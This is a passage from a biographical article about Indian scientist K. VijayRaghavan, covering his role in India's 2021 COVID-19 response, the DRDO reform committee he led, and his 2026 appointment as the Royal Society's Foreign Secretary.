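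The most disputed decision was the authorisation of Covaxin in January 2021, before its final trial had produced any efficacy results. Bharat Biotech, an Indian company, had developed the vaccine with ICMR. The drug regulator's expert committee met on 1 and 2 January and made a recommendation, and the regulator made the final decision. Bharat Biotech's Ella later thanked VijayRaghavan by name, along with several other officials, in a statement that ABLE published. His thanks are evidence that the company valued VijayRaghavan's support, but not that VijayRaghavan urged the regulator to approve the vaccine early.

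The BMJ reported that the All India People's Science Network, which represents several scientists' organisations, called the approval hasty and raised the possibility of political pressure. The trial later put Covaxin's efficacy at about 78 per cent, but that does not answer the objection to approving the vaccine before its efficacy was known.

### Too few genomes

In December 2020 the government formed INSACOG, a group of ten laboratories, to sequence the virus's genome across the country and detect new variants. The Department of Biotechnology coordinated it with the health ministry, ICMR and the Council of Scientific and Industrial Research. VijayRaghavan had left the department almost three years earlier, and his office did not run INSACOG. By its own account, his office did help arrange money from the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, for a second consortium led by the Centre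 for Cellular and Molecular Biology in Hyderabad.

INSACOG aimed to sequence 5 per cent of new cases. By late April 2021 it had sequenced just over 15,000 samples, about a quarter of one per cent of the roughly 5.9 million new cases India had recorded since January. During those months it put only 6,200 of the sequences in GISAID, the international database, according to *‘There are so many hurdles.’ Indian scientists plead with government* (Pulla, 2021) in *Science*.

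Part of the delay came from the government's own rules. In May 2020 the finance ministry had stopped government laboratories from importing goods worth less than 2 billion rupees, to help Indian manufacturers. This made it much harder to buy the chemicals and plastic containers that sequencing machines need, according to The Wire Science. Rakesh Mishra, a genomicist at the Hyderabad centre, compared the restrictions to taking away someone's blanket in winter because it is imported.

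### The appeal for data, 29 April to 4 May 2021

By the end of April, India was reporting nearly 400,000 new cases a day. On 29 April, a group of scientists published an open letter to Modi asking for access to official data. Almost 300 people had signed it when ThePrint reported on it in *Release epidemiological data*, and 740 had signed by 4 May.

They first asked for ICMR's testing records, which included the age, location and health of everyone tested. Gagandeep Kang, a microbiologist at the Christian Medical College in Vellore who signed the letter, said the records could help show whether vaccines were working and whether people with certain illnesses did worse. Outsiders had only state totals. L. S. Shashidhara, a biologist in Pune, told Pulla that even groups modelling the epidemic for the government often lacked the detailed figures. The signatories also asked for more sequencing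 and an end to the import restrictions.

VijayRaghavan's office replied on Friday 30 April with a note titled *Data access and enhancing research collaborations of urgent importance*. The office accepted that the scientists had raised important concerns. It promised that agencies would immediately explain how to get existing data and would open up new data as they collected it. It also said INSACOG would bring more groups into analysis and decisions. The office was more defensive about imports, pointing out that department secretaries had received the power to clear purchases months earlier and that institute directors could decide for themselves, but it promised to remove any bottlenecks.

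It ended with a list of people to contact. Anyone who wanted the testing records still had to apply to an ICMR committee, which would screen the request and pass it to another official group. VijayRaghavan could ask ICMR to share its data, but ICMR kept control of them.

Mukund Thattai wrote on Twitter that day, "We begged for data in March 2020, still begging in April 2021," as quoted in Careers360's *COVID-19*. NCBS had hired him through the young investigator scheme that VijayRaghavan set up there.

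By Tuesday 4 May, when Pulla's article appeared, some scientists had welcomed the speed of the reply, while others doubted that it would change much. Partha Pratim Majumder, a genetic epidemiologist who had signed the letter, noted that the reply gave no dates and that officials had often been late in keeping earlier promises. His criticism was fair. The reply came within a day and conceded most of the scientists' case, but it set no deadline for any agency.

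### "Phase three is inevitable," 5 to 7 May 2021

On 5 May 2021 VijayRaghavan told a government briefing that a third Covid wave was inevitable because so much virus was circulating, though nobody could say when it would come. He wanted the country to prepare for it and for more waves after that. He also said nobody had expected the second wave to be so ferocious, according to Rediff's *3rd Covid wave inevitable, must prepare for more* (2021).

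The warning spread around the world. The German broadcaster DW carried his remarks and noted that India had reported at least 412,262 new infections and 3,980 deaths on 6 May.

He qualified the statement at another briefing on Friday 7 May. ThePrint reported him as saying that with strong measures, some places or even the whole country might escape a third wave, depending on how well states, districts and cities followed the guidance. He asked people to think about where, when and how badly infections rose instead of about waves. He explained that infections go up when the virus has opportunities and down when it runs out of them.

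The Quint's *In a U-Turn, Govt Expert Says Third COVID Wave ‘May Not Happen’* treated this as a complete reversal. He had changed his position, since an inevitable wave could not be avoided. But his explanation on Friday was reasonable on its own, and The Swaddle reported similar concerns among other experts. Bhramar Mukherjee, an epidemiologist at the University of Michigan, thought talk of an inevitable third wave distracted from the second.

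Government sources told ThePrint that the central government thought his first statement had caused unnecessary panic. Someone may therefore have asked him to soften it, although ThePrint did not report that anyone had. India did have a third wave in January 2022, caused by the Omicron variant, which had not yet appeared when he spoke.

### Late, secretive or ignored?

Critics disagreed about whether scientists had failed to warn the government or the government had failed to listen. Nature's *India, Brazil and the human cost of sidelining science* (2021) blamed political leaders for ignoring researchers' advice or acting on it too slowly. Ashish Jha, an American public health expert, similarly told the journalist Karan Thapar that India had declared victory too early, in February, and then let its guard down. Partho Sarothi Ray, a molecular biologist in Kolkata, had warned in April 2020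 of new variants and a deadlier second wave. He blamed both sides and called the result a "manmade disaster" in The Week's *Government and scientific establishment have failed* (2021).

Officials got at least one formal warning. INSACOG had identified the variant B.1.617 in February 2021, as cases rose steeply in Maharashtra. According to Sehgal in *Enough Beds and Oxygen Would Have Saved More People*, an expert panel that included Mishra warned the government about new variants in early March. On 7 March the health minister told a meeting of doctors that India was in the "end game" of the pandemic. Election rallies and the Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage, went ahead. Defenders of the government answered that it is hard to stop such gatherings in a multi-party federal democracy. That is a weak defence of Modi's own rallies, which he could have called off.

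VijayRaghavan's claim that the scale of the wave was a surprise is better supported. Mishra agreed with him, and attributed the high death toll to a shortage of oxygen and hospital beds, not to the new variants. According to Nature's *Data difficulties* (2021), researchers had warned at the start of April that India could reach 100,000 cases a day by the end of the month, but the real figure was almost four times as high. The forecast also shows that a second wave of some size was not a surprise.

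It is much harder to judge what VijayRaghavan himself advised. Thapar had tried unsuccessfully for a year to interview him, Paul and Balram Bhargava, the head of ICMR. In late April 2021, Thapar published 35 questions for them in The Wire, an Indian news site. Among other things, he asked whether they had told Modi to expect a second wave, objected when cities dismantled their temporary hospitals in January, or advised him against holding rallies. Thapar thought all three were far less open than their counterparts in Britain and the United States.

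Such questions do not prove that the advisers kept quiet. An adviser may argue hard in private and say little in public, and often has to if he wants ministers to keep listening. VijayRaghavan's advice to the prime minister before April 2021 was kept secret, so nobody outside government can say whether it was poor or whether it was good and Modi ignored it. The charge that he was too quiet in public is easier to support, because it does not depend on what he said in private.

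His term ended on 2 April 2022, after a one-year extension, according to Indian Mandarins' *Next Principal Scientific Adviser (GoI)* (2022). The government had not yet chosen a successor. Later that month it appointed Ajay Kumar Sood, a physicist from the Indian Institute of Science and a member of PM-STIAC, for three years.

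## Honours, and work since leaving government in 2022

### Prizes and academies

VijayRaghavan won most of his major honours before he moved to Delhi, so they mainly reflect his research and his years at NCBS. The first was the Shanti Swarup Bhatnagar Prize, a national award for scientists aged 45 or under, in 1998. He received a J.C. Bose Fellowship, a government award for senior scientists, in 2006 and the first Infosys Prize in Life Sciences in 2009.

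The Infosys Prize recognised his work on how genes shape muscles, nerves and movement. The Royal Society, which elected him in 2012, also cites his research on the growth of flight muscles. He has also been recognised for helping to build up Indian science. The Free Press Journal's *Scientist Krishnaswamy Vijayraghavan Makes History As First Indian Appointed Foreign Secretary* (2026) credits him with helping to bring international recognition to NCBS and Indian science, and the Academy of Medical Sciences, of which he is a fellow, praises his "inspirational leadership". His research and his leadership are hard to separate, since much of the research came out of the institution he was running.

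The Indian government gave him the Padma Shri, the country's fourth-highest civilian honour, on 26 January 2013. He had become Secretary of the Department of Biotechnology that month, so the award is unlikely to have been for his work there.

Two American learned societies elected VijayRaghavan while he was in government. The US National Academy of Sciences made him a foreign associate in April 2014, according to KIHT, an Indian health technology institute that listed him as its president when he was PSA. The Academy then used that title for members from other countries. The American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia elected him in 2021. The Academy chooses members for original research, but the Society also elects people for public service, so his work in government may have counted there.

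### Back to Bangalore

After his term as PSA, VijayRaghavan returned to NCBS, where he held the Homi Bhabha Chair. He has also served on the science advisory council of Ashoka University, a private university near Delhi, and become a fellow of the International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific academies and unions. These roles are mostly advisory or honorary. His largest known task since 2022 was a review for the Ministry of Defence.

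### The review of DRDO

DRDO, the military research agency, has about 30,000 staff, including some 5,000 scientists (Katoch, 2024, *Restructuring DRDO*). The armed forces have complained for years that its tanks, aircraft and rifles arrive late. In December 2022 the government's auditor reported that 119 of 178 DRDO projects had missed their original deadlines and 49 had taken more than twice as long as planned. The auditor also found that DRDO had declared some projects successful when they had not met key objectives.

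Missiles are the main exception. Even the defence sources who criticised DRDO to ThePrint said it had developed them well and in reasonable time. Two of its systems, Akash and BrahMos, also performed well in Operation Sindoor, India's military action against Pakistan in May 2025.

In August 2023 the defence ministry set up a committee under VijayRaghavan and gave it three months to recommend changes to DRDO. According to ThePrint's sources, the Prime Minister's Office had pushed for this. The committee was to redefine DRDO's role, reduce the number of its laboratories, and find ways to attract good scientists and work with foreign experts.

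Most accounts say the committee had nine members, but ThePrint names nine people besides VijayRaghavan, and the Delhi Policy Group's *Roundtable Discussion on Proposed DRDO Reforms* (2024) counts ten. The members included retired senior officers from all three armed services, a space scientist, an academic from the Indian Institute of Technology, Kanpur, and the ministry's financial adviser. Two came from industry: J. D. Patil of Larsen & Toubro and S. P. Shukla of the Mahindra Group, who was also president of an association of Indian defence companies.

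Sagar (2023) reported in *R&D FACES REALITY* that nobody on the committee came from DRDO, which raised eyebrows at the agency's headquarters. VijayRaghavan did visit the headquarters to talk to people involved in defence research. Leaving DRDO out probably made it easier to criticise the agency, but harder to win over its scientists afterwards. The choice of members was also awkward because two of them worked for companies that might get some of the extra work the committee recommended giving to the private sector.

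IndraStra's *The Raghavan Committee* (2023) noted that the committee's terms resembled those of a 2007 review under P. Rama Rao, which led to a reorganisation of DRDO in 2010. The old complaints persisted in 2023. IndraStra considers that many of Rama Rao's recommendations had taken effect by 2015, whereas ThePrint wrote that governments had implemented very few from several earlier reviews, including his.

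### What the committee proposed

VijayRaghavan's committee submitted its report on 1 January 2024, according to Republic World's *DRDO slated for overhaul as committee advocates game-changing reforms for defense innovation* (2024). Accounts of what it contains come largely from newspapers citing ministry sources. The main proposals were reportedly:

- a Defence Technology Council chaired by the prime minister, with a committee under it headed jointly by the Chief of Defence Staff, India's most senior military officer, and the PSA
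- a new Department of Defence Science, Technology and Innovation, to work with universities, start-ups and private companies
- separate people in the posts of DRDO chairman and department secretary, which one person had traditionally held together
- 10 national laboratories in place of DRDO's 41
- four national test facilities that private companies could use
- an end to DRDO's work on prototypes and technology demonstrators, with selected private or state-owned companies taking over development and production
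- 100 new graduates a year, and a median staff age of 35

The first proposal would have given VijayRaghavan's old office a formal share in directing military research. That would have been a considerable change, because when he held the post he mostly had to persuade ministries to act.

The committee traced nearly 60 per cent of project delays to problems inside DRDO, such as lacking a critical technology when a project needed it, according to RNA Media's *DRDO Restructuring Gathers Pace As PMO Pushes Long-Stalled Reforms* (2025). Another 17 to 18 per cent came from the armed forces changing their requirements, and bureaucratic hurdles caused a significant share of the rest. The auditor had found that even DRDO's high-priority "mission-mode" projects, which are supposed to use proven technology, had a history of failure. If both findings are right, DRDO was often starting projects before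 the technology was ready.

This is a good argument for having DRDO concentrate on research, but a weaker one for merging laboratories, since a merger does not by itself supply a missing technology. The case for mergers rests more on duplication and the distribution of money. Nearly half of DRDO's budget has historically gone to two laboratories, in Bangalore and Hyderabad, although the plan would still give those cities four of the ten new laboratories.

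### Who objected

Sagar (2024) writes in *DO OR DIE FOR DRDO* that by late February 2024 a group of senior defence scientists was opposing the report on several counts. Katoch, a retired lieutenant general who supported the reforms, expected particular resistance to the proposal on prototypes because he thought DRDO would want to keep building them to control more money.

He gave no evidence for that motive, and there is a more respectable reason to object. Engineers build prototypes to find out whether an idea works outside the laboratory, and an agency that never builds one may lose touch with what soldiers can use. However, military sources told ThePrint that DRDO had advertised prototypes with no thought for mass production. That complaint might justify involving manufacturers earlier, but it does not show that DRDO should stop building prototypes.

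Katoch compared the plan to the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which pays universities, companies and government institutes to do its research. The comparison is loose because, as he noted, the American agency has no laboratories, while DRDO would keep ten large ones.

### What the government had adopted by December 2026

The government gave DRDO three months to comment and planned to carry out the recommendations in phases after that. In August 2024 a member of parliament asked whether the government intended to overhaul the agency completely. The junior defence minister, Sanjay Seth, answered yes, but added only that the committee had "suggested certain reforms", according to The Week's *Committee has suggested certain reforms to overhaul functioning of DRDO Govt* (2024). He did not say which reforms the government accepted.

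Little then happened for about a year. RNA Media blamed resistance inside DRDO, where scientists believed that the government had shelved the proposals. By September 2025 the Prime Minister's Office had taken over supervision. It put in charge a senior diplomat who had overseen reforms at India's space agency and its main nuclear research centre, and aimed to finish by 1 January 2026, DRDO's foundation day.

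It missed that date, although two changes later in 2026 were in line with the committee's ideas. In June the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, gave DRDO wider financial powers, which he said would speed up the production and delivery of new systems to the armed forces, according to News On AIR's *Defence Minister Rajnath Singh releases DFP-2026 for DRDO* (2026). The committee had reportedly wanted simpler approvals and purchasing. But people were complaining about DRDO's paperwork long before the committee existed, so its report may not have prompted the change.

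The second change is closer to a specific proposal. DRDO had been without a chairman since Samir Kamat's extended term ended in May 2026. In early December the government appointed Jagannath Nayak, who ran the agency's missile work, as chairman. It made the defence secretary, Rajesh Kumar Singh, department secretary as an extra duty until 31 October 2027, according to Prokerala's *Scientist Jagannath Nayak named as new DRDO Chairman* (2026). Business Standard's *Jagannath Nayak appointed DRDO chairman; defence secretary to head DDR&D* (2026) reported that this is the first time in more than four decades that DRDO's full-time chief has not also been the department's secretary.

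The government has therefore separated the two posts, but the committee reportedly wanted a secretary who would concentrate on science and technology in a new department. Instead, the department still has its old name, and its secretary is a civil servant who already has another demanding job. The arrangement could be a first step or a stopgap. Rana (2026), in *Missile scientist Nayak to head DRDO after six-month vacancy*, described Nayak as inheriting delays, cost overruns and "a sweeping reform agenda", so he seems to have most of the work still to do.

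### Foreign Secretary of the Royal Society

On 1 December 2026, the Royal Society announced that VijayRaghavan would be its Foreign Secretary. He is the first Indian in the post and, because he will stay in Bangalore, the first person to hold it from overseas. The appointment also makes him a vice-president of the Society, according to the Hindustan Times' *K Vijay Raghavan becomes 1st Indian to be appointed Royal Society foreign* (2026).

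The Royal Society's Foreign Secretary looks after its relations with scientists and academies in other countries, and is unrelated to the British cabinet minister of the same title. Khanna (2026), in *Professor Vijayraghavan Makes History At UK's Royal Society*, describes the job as strengthening international cooperation and using science diplomacy to address global problems. Eastern Eye's *Indian Scientist Makes History With Royal Society Appointment* (2026) traces the post's origins to 1723, while the Society celebrated its 300th anniversary in 2024.

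Some of this is committee work. Robin Grimes, a materials scientist at Imperial College London, began his time as the Royal Society's Foreign Secretary by representing it at a council meeting of European academies. The meeting covered the pandemic and the promises governments had made at the COP26 climate conference, according to Duncan in *Imperial professor takes over prestigious Royal Society Foreign Secretary role*.

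The job can also involve work in places where ordinary diplomacy is difficult. Martyn Poliakoff and Richard Catlow, who held the post in succession before Grimes, won an American award for science diplomacy in February 2026. During their terms, North Korean, British and American scientists began working together on Mount Paektu, a volcano on the border of North Korea and China. The two men also promoted research in sub-Saharan Africa and strengthened scientific ties with Europe after Brexit, according to the Royal Society's *Richard Catlow and Martyn Poliakoff receive AAAS David and Betty Hamburg Award* (2026).

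VijayRaghavan shares the post with Alison Noble, a biomedical engineer who will stay until 2028, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Indian Scientist Makes History With Appointment to UK's Royal Society* (2026). The Royal Society (2023) had already confirmed Noble and Mark Walport as joint Foreign Secretaries in July 2023, so sharing the post is not a special arrangement for someone living abroad. Still, having a colleague in Britain should make it easier to do the job from India.

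VijayRaghavan is probably taking Walport's place. Walport is a former government adviser too, having served as the British government's chief scientific adviser from 2013 to 2017.

In a statement on his appointment, VijayRaghavan said that the world faces "significant global challenges, from climate change to artificial intelligence, which require international collaboration". He argued that the Royal Society could act as an "honest broker" by bringing together experts from different fields and countries. He said science diplomacy was particularly useful for dealing with complex situations and contradictory viewpoints through trusted, evidence-based advice.

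These are general remarks of the kind people make on taking up a post. He gave AI as an example of a shared problem but did not say which risks worried him or what countries should agree to do about them. The idea of an honest broker is more specific, and harder to live up to. In 2021, scientists complained that they could not see India's COVID-19 data, and journalists complained that they could not question VijayRaghavan about his advice. At the Royal Society he will not be speaking for a government, which should leave him freer to give advice in public.
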